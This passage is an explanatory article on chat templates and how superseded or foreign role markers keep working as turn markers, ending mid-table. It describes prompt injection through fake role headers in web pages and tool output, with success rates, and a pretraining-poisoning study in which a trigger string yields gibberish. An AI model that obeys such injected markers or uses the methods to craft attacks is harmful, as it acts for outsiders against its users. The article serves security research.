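# How old conversation formats persist in language models after the chat template changes

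## What is a chat template, and why do models change theirs?

A large language model continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work the same way. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, begins by saying that models trained for chat still only continue a sequence of tokens.

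To build a chat model, a developer takes a base model, which has been pretrained on general text, and trains it further (post-training) on example conversations. Each example is a list of messages, and each message has a role: system for standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model, and often tool for the output of a search or a piece of code. The model can only process a sequence of tokens, so a rule called the chat template converts the list into one. The template puts a role marker before each message, usually puts another marker after it, and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After the model has trained on thousands of these examples, the most likely continuation of that opening marker is an assistant's reply. The model writes the reply and then a stop marker, at which point the software stops generating and returns the text. Hugging Face warns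 that if the template leaves out the final opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A model can therefore work out who is speaking only from the markers and the meaning of the words. Outsiders can exploit this through prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Some injected text imitates role markers, so it looks like a new turn from someone with more authority.

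Developers replace their templates every year or two, but the old markers persist. A model's native format is the template its developer last trained it on and serves it with. The model may also encounter a superseded format, which the same developer used earlier and has since dropped, or a foreign format, which belongs to another developer's models. The question is whether superseded and foreign markers still work as real turn markers for the model.

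### One exchange in four formats

In a short example conversation, a user asks for the capital of France, the assistant answers "Paris", and the user asks what there is to do there. The three messages are the same in every template, but what surrounds them differs.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used plain-text speaker labels, which mark roles with ordinary words. In the example in Anthropic's migration guide, the whole conversation is a single string: two line breaks, "Human:", the question, two more line breaks, "Assistant:", the answer, and so on until a last "Assistant:" with nothing after it. A turn has no closing marker and ends where the next label begins. Anthropic required the first turn to be the human's and the last to be the assistant's, and its examples of rejected prompts include one with a single line break before "Assistant:" instead of two.

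OpenAI introduced ChatML (Chat Markup Language) in 2023. After the company stopped maintaining its description of the format, edwardzjl (2023) saved a copy in *openai's chat markup language*. Each message begins with a special token, followed by the role as an ordinary word, a line break, the text and a second special token that closes the message. Meta's Llama 3 puts the role between two tokens that open and close a header, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. A blank line, the text and an end-of-turn token follow.

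Harmony, the most elaborate of the four formats, is used by gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes messages that have a channel as well as a role. The channels are "analysis" for the model's reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls, and "final" for answers that the user sees. The earlier answer "Paris" is therefore in the final channel, as is an earlier assistant turn in the gpt-oss-20b transcript in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026). The reasoning that led to "Paris" is absent because OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning from past turns. OpenAI's sample prompt begins with a system message that gives the model's identity, two dates, a reasoning level, and the valid channels.

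| Format | Before the user's words | After the user's words | Last thing before the model writes | How the reply ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human/Assistant labels | Two line breaks and "Human:" | Nothing until the next label | Two line breaks and "Assistant:" | No visible marker; the service reports a stop |
| ChatML | Message-start token, the word "user", a line break | Message-end token and a line break | Message-start token and the word "assistant" | Message-end token |
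| Llama 3 | Header-start token, the word "user", header-end token, a blank line | End-of-turn token | A complete header with the word "assistant" | End-of-turn token |
| Harmony | Start token, the word "user", message token | End token | Start token and the word "assistant" | Return token after a final answer, call token after a tool call |

The return token in the bottom row comes from a list of Harmony's tokens by Modal, a cloud computing company.

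In all three of the newer formats in the table, the role is an ordinary English word, the same "user" that appears in software manuals, and only the delimiters around it are special tokens. A Harmony prompt stops before the channel, so the model has to write the channel itself. In OpenAI's sample response, the model writes a line of reasoning, closes that message, opens another with a new start token and the word "assistant", and calls a weather tool. Because the model normally writes role markers, it is harder to tell when one in its output is a mistake.

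None of these choices is technically necessary. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment on how models treat identical text under different roles, had to record the markers for each model because different model families marked the same role with entirely different token sequences. The template is set in post-training, so even models built on the same base can use different ones. Hugging Face's guide shows two chat models built on Mistral-7B. Mistral's own version puts instruction tags around the user's message, while Zephyr labels each turn with its role.

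### One token or several pieces

The same written marker can reach a model in two different ways, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into vocabulary entries. *Control Tokens*, a guide from the French model developer Mistral, explains the difference because the company switched from one way to the other.

Mistral's first format enclosed each user message in the tags [INST] and [/INST]. The tokenizer treated these tags as ordinary text and might split each into three subword tokens, one for the letters and one for each bracket. Mistral found several problems with this. The tags used three tokens where one would do, in every turn of every conversation. A user could also type the tags into a message, and after tokenization nothing distinguished them from the template's own. Finally, a model always trained on "https" as a single token may perform poorly when given "http"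 followed by a separate "s", and tags made of text carry the same risk wherever they touch the surrounding text.

Mistral addressed this by adding a new vocabulary entry for each tag at the fine-tuning stage and having the template insert the entries' numbers directly. Mistral calls these entries control tokens. The more general term is reserved token, which means a vocabulary entry set aside for structure, with its own number and learned vector. In Mistral's design, no string of characters produces that number. The company's documentation still shows the tags, but only as readable names, and a tag typed by a user is split into the same pieces as before.

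Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, encodes a user's "Hello" and the opening of the assistant's turn as seven tokens. The message-start marker, number 100264, occurs twice, and the message-end marker, 100265, occurs once. The other four are ordinary tokens for "user", a line break, "Hello" and "assistant". The tokenizer converts the text of the two markers into their reserved numbers only if the code explicitly allows it, but then it does so wherever the text occurs, including inside a user's message. Reserved tokens therefore protect a conversation only as far as the software around the model keeps user text from being converted into them. Microsoft advises developers to keep end users from entering the markers at all. OpenAI's ChatML document makes the same point, labelling the single-string form "unsafe" and comparing the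 danger to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

The two encodings also differ in when the model learns them. When a developer adds a token at fine-tuning, the model learns its meaning only from formatted conversations. The pieces of a text tag appear in pretraining data, so they already have associations from it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead used one tokenizer, including Harmony's markers, at every stage of training. The markers were therefore in the vocabulary from the start, though a model can learn how to read a token only from sequences that contain it. How much any of this changes a model's behaviour has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the tokenizer's design.

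### How the formats have changed

OpenAI introduced ChatML on 1 March 2023, when it gave programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT. Earlier GPT models had taken unstructured text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the new ones took messages with metadata, though these were still turned into tokens "under the hood". OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the format, saying that marking the source of each piece of text would be a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". Each message's header named only the speaker at first, but OpenAI said it would later hold more information.

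Less public information is available about what came next. A developer with the username hanchung.lee noted on OpenAI's forum that the ChatML file had disappeared from the company's Python library after version 1.0 and asked when an updated version would appear. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that there were no current plans to publish it again. Another user in the thread claimed that the models had already switched to different tokens with the June 2023 versions, but OpenAI did not confirm this there. The next public example appeared on 8 May 2024 in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It shows one message in token form, with special tokens for the start, the recipient, the content and the end of the turn. OpenAI wrote only that a message "might appear" this way, but the format shown differs from both ChatML and the later Harmony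 format.

Harmony followed in August 2025. OpenAI's stated reasons for it are the new abilities it supports. Channels let a model make tool calls during its reasoning and show users a plan before it acts, and roles support a ranking of whose instructions take priority. OpenAI adds in the notes to its Harmony software that the format imitates its current programming interface, and that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without it. OpenAI presents Harmony as the format of the gpt-oss series, so the move from ChatML to Harmony is a change in the format OpenAI documents and doesn't show that it retrained any one model to switch formats.

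The role name "system" has changed meaning between formats. In ChatML, it was the role for the application developer's instructions. The 2024 *Model Spec* renamed that role "developer" and added a higher-ranked "platform" role for OpenAI's own messages. Harmony uses "system" again, but ranks it above "developer". An old format and the current one can therefore share a role name but give it different levels of authority.

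Anthropic changed its API's conversation format in early 2024. Its guide *Upgrading to the Messages API*, whose sample prompt is dated 4 March 2024, told customers to send a list of messages instead of a single string containing "Human:" and "Assistant:". The new interface could handle images, checked requests better and returned more useful errors, and it was the only way to use the Claude 3 models. One of the guide's new-style examples still gives the speaker's role as "human", although the guide prescribes "user". Anthropic's *Completions* reference page still describes the old interface, with a warning that future models will not work with it.

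Anthropic's guides describe the programming interface, which defines what a customer sends, but not the chat template, which defines what the model reads. They therefore do not establish that "Human:" and "Assistant:" ever left the token sequence. Counting these labels as a superseded format for recent Claude models is an inference.

Mistral numbers its tokenizer versions but doesn't date them. Version 1 encoded the instruction tags as text, and every later version uses control tokens. Versions 2 and 3 differ only in how they handle tools. Tekken, a variant of version 3, uses different tokenizing software and no longer adds a space at each encoding step. Mistral is an unusually clean case because its old and current instruction tags are written the same way and differ mainly in how they are encoded.

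Meta has changed its format twice without explaining either change. Llama 2 put instruction tags around the user's message, much as Mistral did, and placed the system message inside the first user message, in its own tags. Meta's Llama 2 page shows no marker to open the assistant's turn. In *How to construct prompts for Llama 2 and chat with it?*, liminma (2023) was already working out this format on 24 July 2023. Llama 3 introduced the headers described above. Llama 3.1 kept the same format for multi-turn conversations, as Meta states on a page whose sample prompt carries the date 23 July 2024, but its list of roles now included one for tool output, named "ipython". Llama 4, with training data up to August 2024, kept the layout but renamed the tokens, swapping the words in the header markers and dropping a suffix from the end-of-turn marker. The Llama 3 header markers are not on what Meta's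 Llama 4 page describes as the complete list of special tokens, so a Llama 3 header presumably reaches a Llama 4 model as ordinary pieces of text.

Of these changes, only OpenAI's first and Mistral's had resistance to injection as a stated aim. The rest came with new features or with no explanation. A common standard is unlikely to stop templates from changing. Hugging Face considered a single format when it built a way to store each model's template with its tokenizer, but *Chat Templates* (2023) concluded that it was too late because several important models had already been trained with very different formats.

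### Three things "persistence" can mean

People who say an old format persists in a model may mean any of three effects, and each needs a separate test.

A model may obey a marker from a superseded or foreign template that appears inside a user's message or a web page, even when the conversation itself is in the native format. It treats the text after the marker as a new turn from whoever the marker names. This is the effect that matters for prompt injection. Experimenters measure it by putting the marker in text that the model should treat only as data and checking whether the model acts on what follows.

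A model may also keep its trained behaviour when somebody writes the entire conversation in the old format. It would then still answer well, refuse what it should refuse and stop when it is done. Hugging Face warned in a 2023 post that a wrong template can cause "severe, silent performance degradation", which suggests that this kind of persistence is weak, but the post gives no figures and was written when models were much less capable.

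The remaining possibility is that the model generates the old marker itself. It finishes an answer, produces "Human:" instead of its native stop marker, and may then generate the user's next question.

A model can show one of these effects without the others. A developer might train a model to ignore stray markers in web pages without changing its fluency in the old format, or a model might never write an old marker but still obey one. None of these effects alone proves that a trace of earlier training remains. A capable reader who has never seen a given template can usually guess what "User:" at the start of a line is for, and a language model may be doing no more than that. If a model responds as strongly to another developer's format that it has rarely seen as to its own developer's old one, general reading skill is the likelier explanation.

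## Where does a model learn formats it is not served with, and why would retraining leave them in place?

Anthropic's "Human:" label is older than Claude. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned a base model into an assistant by putting a long prompt before each conversation. The prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 fictional conversations that two of them had written without much planning. The model answered the next question in the same style and then wrote "Human:", and the software stopped it there. The team also fine-tuned a second model to predict without the prompt what the first predicted with it, which put the pattern into the weights. They posted the prompt on a public web page, where anyone collecting training text could find it.

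Nobody seems to have traced how the label spread from there into general web text, but parts of the path are easy to see. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with its early assistants that uses the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:". Other groups reused it for post-training, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is one example. Anthropic's API also required both labels before Claude 3, so they appeared in customers' code and in explanations of the API.

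Labels of this kind would probably have been common even without Anthropic. A base model given a bare question may continue with another question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists this among the usual failures, along with repeating the question, and reports that putting a simple template around the question consistently gets base models to respond. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell write that before developers had formal role tokens, people put "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" after it.

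Public collections of chatbot conversations are another source. For an experiment on simulating human users, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) formatted two of them, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, as lines labelled "User:" and "Assistant:". Base models then continued from a final "User:" without instructions. In MultiWOZ, an older set of dialogues, the machine's lines were labelled "SYSTEM", which gives that role name a third meaning besides the two OpenAI has used. The experiment shows that turning a list of messages into a plain transcript takes little work, but it doesn't show that any model was pretrained on such text.

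A model can learn reserved tokens from documentation. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) searched models' vocabularies for tokens that the models had barely been trained on. Special tokens such as the one for a masked word should have been among them, but many looked trained. The paper's likely explanation is that code repositories and guides to language models print these tokens as text, and some tokenizers convert that text into the token's reserved number. If so, a model can learn a chat template's tokens from a web page that explains the template. This applies only to tokens in the model's own vocabulary, since the tokenizer would split any other marker into pieces.

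*OLMoTrace* (2025) matches the output of three open models against everything they were trained on, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A similar search could measure how much training text uses each format by counting the format's markers, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

### Chat data in pretraining

Developers also add chat data to a model before post-training begins. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) described this practice as increasingly common and repeated their experiments on a model whose developers had not intentionally added such data.

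Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found signs of this in the Qwen2.5 base models. They gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. With no template, the Qwen2.5 models answered every question. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant and labelled the turns.

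Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers, and test scores fit this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template and 0.0% with the User/Assistant template, although the User/Assistant template also required special tags around the reasoning and the answer. A base model can apparently learn a lot from chat data without learning to handle any particular markers well.

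*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes short runs of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, using the same chat examples with and without ChatML-style reserved tokens. When the data contained the tokens, the model wrote them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team attributed the problem to tokens that the model had not seen in pretraining. They removed both the tokens and the template from the final data, so the base model saw these examples with plain line breaks in place of the markers.

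*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an opposite case, in which the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, and concludes that the chat format comes from post-training. That may be right for the reserved tokens, but the result doesn't show whether the base model had learned plain-text labels.

### Earlier versions and other companies' models

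A model can also retain an old format from earlier post-training of the same weights. If a developer builds a new version by continuing to train the old chat model, the new version starts with what the old one learned about its markers. If the developer starts again from a new base model, the old format can return only through the training data. Companies rarely say which they did. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes this clear in its account of its format changes, so this route is plausible for their models but undocumented.

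Training on another model's output is much better documented. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes two early examples: Alpaca, trained on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Vicuna, trained on conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. The Olmo 3 team had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write some of the reasoning in its midtraining data. Models also train on other models' output by accident, because the web now contains so much machine-written text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says this can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama or Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively unaffected.

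A model trained on another model's output mostly learns how that model writes, so a similar writing style is limited evidence that it also learned the other model's markers. The output normally reaches a new developer as text, after software has removed the markers, and the developer then wraps it in their own template. The original markers remain only if somebody saved the raw transcript or the other model put them in the text by mistake.

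Sometimes a developer adopts another developer's whole template. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates of two models that generate text by filling in blanks. LLaDA-8B uses Llama 3's headers, and Dream-7B uses ChatML. The Qwen template in Liu and colleagues' test also uses ChatML. So a format that OpenAI has replaced may be the standard format for another company's model, and new conversations in it keep appearing.

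### Memory or inference

This exposure may matter less than it seems, because the model could be inferring what a header means using only its general ability to interpret text. In that case, the old format has not persisted.

Some evidence for this comes from Ye and colleagues, who put the same command into web pages in 212 different wrappers and measured how strongly gpt-oss-20b represented it as something the user had said. Their measure, Userness, is the probability that a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, assigns to the user role. ChatML scored highest, followed by the word "USER" in square brackets, Harmony's own header with the role name in capitals, and then the formats of Google's Gemma and of Llama 3. ChatML is an older format that the model's developer has since replaced, while Gemma's and Llama's formats come from other developers. Memory could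 explain why ChatML came first, but it explains the bracketed label less well, because that label matches none of the templates described so far. The model may well have seen labels in brackets during training, though, so the ranking is compatible with both accounts.

A model can also learn to use markers that have no meaningful name. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers with the questions left blank. Its responses won 43.3% of comparisons with those of a normally tuned model, where 50% would mean equal quality. When the team replaced the user and assistant tags with "A" and "B", it won 41.8%. A model can evidently learn what a marker is for from its position alone. So if an old marker with an uninformative name still works, the more likely reason is that the model remembers it from earlier training.

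An experimenter could separate the two explanations more cleanly by inventing several markers with the same role word, length and punctuation style as the old one. If the model only infers the speaker, it should respond about equally to the old marker and the invented ones. A stronger response to the old marker would suggest that the model remembers it. Several invented markers are needed because any single one might happen to resemble something in the training data.

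Publication dates offer another check on whether a model learned a format from its training data. Harmony became public in August 2025, so a Llama 3.1 model from July 2024 can't have memorised it. Any response to Harmony's markers must come from inference or from their resemblance to older formats. A later Llama model's training data might include text about Harmony. If that model's response to Harmony had risen more than its response to invented markers, exposure would be a good explanation.

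Small details can also help show whether a model has learned an old format or is only inferring what its labels mean. Anthropic's old interface, for example, required two line breaks before "Assistant:" instead of one. The label means the same thing either way, so a model that responds much more strongly to two line breaks has probably learned the format itself. So has a model that writes an exact old marker when nothing in the conversation contains it.

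The best experiment would be to train two models on data that differ only in whether they contain the format. Olmo 3's comparison comes close, and its result was clearly due to memory, since the models began writing the tokens after training on data that contained them. But it only tested what the models write, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would obey an old marker in somebody else's text. Memory and inference can also operate together, with a model inferring the role of any header but responding more strongly to the ones it saw in training.

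### Why training on a new format can miss the old one

Suppose a model has learned an old marker, and the developer retrains it on conversations in a new format that never contain that marker. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affected predictions on the training examples. The model's response to the old marker can therefore change only through weights that it also uses for the new format.

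This can be put as an approximation. If *L*<sub>new</sub> is the error on the new examples and *R*<sub>old</sub> is the response to the old marker, one small training step of size *η* changes the response by about

Δ*R*<sub>old</sub> ≈ −*η* ∇*R*<sub>old</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>new</sub>

Each ∇ lists, for every weight, how much the quantity after it would change if that weight increased slightly. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the overlap. If no weight affects both quantities, the overlap is zero and the old response doesn't change. Otherwise, the old response may strengthen or weaken.

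A toy model with three weights shows one possible outcome. How strongly the model treats text as a user's turn is the sum of two numbers, one specific to the marker in front of the text and one shared by all markers. The developer first trains the response to the new marker up from 1 to 3. Both numbers contribute equally, so ordinary training raises each by 1. Later, the developer decides that the model responds too strongly to the new marker and trains the response back down to 1.

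| Stage | Old marker's number | New marker's number | Shared number | Response to old marker | Response to new marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After training the new response up to 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After training it back down to 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first round of training makes the old marker stronger, although the model never sees it. The second round only removes that increase. The shared part might be much larger or smaller in a real model, and this toy example ignores context, such as whether the marker is in a web page or in the conversation.

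Real training runs support both parts of the argument. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes chat tokens that were in the vocabulary from the start but not in the early training data. Their vectors began as random numbers and didn't change until midtraining. In the larger model, the random vectors then made training unstable, so the team reset each one to the average of the vectors for the pieces of the token's written name. A new token made this way starts with associations that the model learned from ordinary text.

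Training in one format can also change how a model behaves in another, because both formats use the same weights. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first tried to teach chat models new facts by training them on sentences with no chat template, which strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. The researchers then wrapped every sentence as a user message so that the models would keep to their templates. The paper gives no figures for the damage, but the training had evidently changed weights that the models needed to answer in their native format.

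Unlike reserved tokens, the tokens that make up a plain-text label such as "Human:" occur in all kinds of conversation, so their vectors change when the model trains on a new format. These changes come from how the tokens are used in other sentences, which may have little to do with their use as a label.

The argument that retraining leaves old formats in place is also weaker for writing old markers than for reading them. Training lowers the probability of every token except the one that came next. Suppose a model used to write "Human:" when it finished an answer. Each new example has a different stop marker in that position, so training directly lowers the probability of "Human:" there. Training has no comparable effect on how the model responds to an old marker in its input. A model might therefore stop writing an old marker long before it stops responding to one.

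### What fine-tuning overwrites

Fine-tuning can make an ability seem to vanish while leaving most of it in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose training they fully controlled. One model learned to count letters in a string, and in the most extreme setting 99.9% of its counting exercises were about the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, which changes the weights only a little at each step, the team could bring back the old ability by deleting 5 to 15 neurons, though this made the new ability worse. They use the term "wrapper"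 for the part that fine-tuning added.

Their second experiment is closer to a change of template. They took models that write short children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and tried to remove the twists by further training. The simplest method was to filter stories with twists out of the new data, much as a new set of chat examples leaves out the old markers. After this training, 44% or 69% of the stories still had a twist, depending on the learning rate, compared with 12% for a model that had never trained on stories with twists. Two more elaborate methods lowered the figure to between 12% and 50%.

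The team then trained the models to write twists again. After 30 steps, the six fine-tuned models each included one in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the model learning about twists for the first time. That model caught up by step 3,000, reaching 81%. So even where fine-tuning had hidden the ability, the models usually recovered it faster than a new model learned it. The individual percentages are rough. All but one of the 28 in the table match rounded sixteenths, which suggests that each came from very few stories.

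These models were tiny, and their fine-tuning was simple compared with what assistants go through today. Jain and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate could change the underlying computation, particularly when the data allowed no shortcut such as adding one. Long post-training might erase more of an old format than a short run would, but their results are a reason not to assume the format has been erased just because it no longer appears in the model's normal behaviour.

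To test how far the effects of fine-tuning spread to other inputs, Hewitt and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B on one narrow task each and then gave them general requests. In comparisons with a normally tuned model, a version trained only on school mathematics problems won 23.7% of the time and one trained only on poems won 22.9%, while the base model without fine-tuning won 2.4%. The mathematics and poetry models both answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The mathematics model kept to the style of its training data mainly when the request resembled a mathematics problem. Its answers to most other requests showed only traces of that style, such as a row of hash marks and a number at the end. An exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which replied to almost everything with a chess game.

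In most of these runs, the broad skill of answering the request spread to unfamiliar inputs, but the narrow habits of the training data did not. If format training works the same way, a model could get better at answering in every format but apply a rule such as "only these markers open a turn" mainly to inputs that look like the new template. None of these experiments tested role markers, so this is a guess.

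Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In 0.1% of the data, they put fake chats that taught one of four unwanted behaviours, written as plain text in ChatML and the templates of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon. They then gave the models ordinary post-training in a native format that used reserved tokens and matched none of those five. Three of the four behaviours survived. In the clearest case, the fake chats had paired a particular string in the user's message with a meaningless reply. After post-training, some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts that contained the string.

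What the models learned from conversations in foreign formats therefore affected their behavior in their own format, so they must have represented the formats partly in the same way. The experiment didn't measure whether the foreign markers still worked as markers.

Complying with harmful requests was the one behaviour that did not survive post-training. Post-training included safety examples that taught the models to refuse such requests, but the ordinary chat data did not address the meaningless replies. We would expect this result from the argument about shared weights, though Zhang and colleagues offer another possible reason: their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly. The old training still had some effect, because the string changed the models' responses, often making them incoherent.

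## Do models treat old and foreign markers as real turns?

Models often respond to role markers from templates they are not served with, though usually much less than to their own, and a few models barely respond. Some experiments look inside a model to see whether it represents the text after a marker as coming from the speaker the marker names. Others put markers around an instruction in a web page or a tool's output and count how often the model obeys. Nearly all of this evidence concerns foreign formats, and the few cases that come close to testing an old one are ambiguous.

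### How a role probe works

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of its layers. A token's activations contain the information the model has computed about it so far, which may include who is speaking. Ye and colleagues built probes to test whether it does, and wanted them to learn only the effect of the markers. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would have been misleading, because users mostly write questions and requests, and the probe could have learned to recognise those instead.

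They therefore began with text that had no speaker. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of pretraining text. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the model's native markers for a different role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool). They then ran the model on all the copies, about 1.28 million tokens, and recorded activations only for the passages, not the markers. Because the five copies contain the same words, any difference in their activations must come from what surrounds them. Some templates allow a final answer only after a block of reasoning, which places the assistant copy later in the sequence. The team added random filler to the other copies to keep the positions comparable.

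The probe is a logistic regression with one outcome per role. For a token with activations *h*, it computes a score for each role *r*, using weights *w<sub>r</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>r</sub>* fitted to the training data:

*s<sub>r</sub>* = *w<sub>r</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>r</sub>*

It then turns the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*r* | *h*) = e<sup>*s<sub>r</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*q*</sub> e<sup>*s<sub>q</sub>*</sup>

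Userness is this probability for the user role. If a token scored 2 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for each of the other three roles, its Userness would be 56% (7.39 / 13.11) and its "Toolness" would be 21%.

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it worked both on neutral passages held out of its training and on real conversations, a kind of text absent from its training data. In a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the user's words an average Userness of 74%. When the team deleted every role marker and ran the conversation again, the average was 75%. Writing like a user evidently changes the model's activations in much the same way as a user marker does.

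They then made the two signals conflict by placing user messages from 200 conversations inside tool markers, as if the text had come from a search or a web page. If the markers determined the role, Userness would fall to about zero.

| Model | Userness inside user markers | Userness inside tool markers | Toolness inside tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
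| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

These were the models' own markers, and they made little difference to text that sounded like a user. So an old or foreign marker doesn't have to pass as a valid part of the native template to have an effect. The model already relies heavily on hints about who is speaking, and the marker may only have to be one more.

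### A ChatML header in a model trained on Harmony

Ye and colleagues tested such hints with their 212 wrappers. They asked gpt-oss-20b, working as an agent with access to a computer, to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. Of the wrappers, 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, and 42 were user, assistant and tool headers from the templates of 14 other models. Another 67 were chat headers with altered capitals or spacing, or with parts missing, and 30 were controls that gave no hint of a role. The team measured Userness only on the words of the command, so a high score means the wrapper changed how the model represented the text inside it.

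ChatML's user header ranked first. Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% (about ten wrappers). The role name could also lower the score. The five lowest-ranked wrappers all presented the command as a tool call, a tool's output or an assistant's message, and one of them was a pair of Mistral-style tool-result tags. So gpt-oss-20b was responding to the role a foreign header named, not just to header-like text. Ye and colleagues report in their web article that even without a header, writing "User:" before the command was enough to raise Userness.

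The wrappers apparently did not include a correctly written Harmony header. The closest match in the top five has its role name in capitals, so the ranking doesn't show that ChatML has more influence on this model than its native format.

The team then measured obedience in 1,000 trials, each with a randomly chosen wrapper and one of ten Wikipedia articles. The model carried out the command in 2% of trials in the lowest Userness group and 70% in the highest. Part of this difference could reflect which role a wrapper named, so they fitted a second regression that controlled for the named role. Their estimate implies that each extra 10 percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of obedience by about 1.8. At the same level of Userness, naming the user instead of the assistant still multiplied the odds by about 2.3, so the probe doesn't capture all of a wrapper's effect on obedience.

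A thousand trials over 212 wrappers average fewer than five per wrapper. The 70% is the rate for a group of wrappers, so it can't be taken as the rate for ChatML. The ranking also comes from only one model of moderate size. A linear probe can find only information that a weighted sum of activations captures.

It is also disputed whether the role representation causes the model to comply. Mogford, a professional security tester who repeated parts of the study on a single consumer graphics card, got results in the same direction but could not show this causal link. Using 16 harmful requests accompanied by fake reasoning, he first shifted the model's activations along the direction that the probe had found. Compliance hardly changed, but a direction made specifically to alter compliance also had little effect, so the method was probably too weak to test the claim. He then replaced the activations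 of the whole fake passage, which cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much.

A co-author replied that the probe was only ever meant to measure the model's sense of role, not to drive it. In his view, the causal argument rests mainly on the wrapper experiment, where the command stayed fixed and only the claimed speaker varied. That is a good answer for the question of old and foreign markers. Because the team also picked the wrappers at random, the wrappers did cause the differences in obedience. Whether they worked through Userness or something correlated with it matters for a theory of prompt injection, but a foreign header that gets a command obeyed is working as a marker in either case.

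### Seven templates on nine models

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) looked only at behaviour, but across many more models. The researchers placed an unwanted instruction in a tool's output, either as plain text or inside a chat template, and counted how often the model followed it. The template version put an attention-grabbing opening line under a system header and the instruction under a user header. They tested templates from seven models on nine models, including three whose developers keep their templates private.

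Chang and colleagues used two benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases and checks whether a model calls the attacker's tool after reading the poisoned output. The 389 cases from AgentDojo are longer tasks in banking, travel and the messaging program Slack, and an attack succeeds only if the model completes everything the injected instruction asks for. The table gives attack success rates in percent for five of the models. The researchers took ChatML from Qwen3, which uses it as its native format.

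| Model and benchmark | Plain text | ChatML | Harmony | Grok-2's template | Gemma 3's template | Own template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, InjecAgent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.1 (Harmony) |
| gpt-oss-120b, AgentDojo | 0.3 | 10.8 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 51.4 (Harmony) |
| GLM-4.5, InjecAgent | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.2 |
| GLM-4.5, AgentDojo | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | no result | 20.3 |
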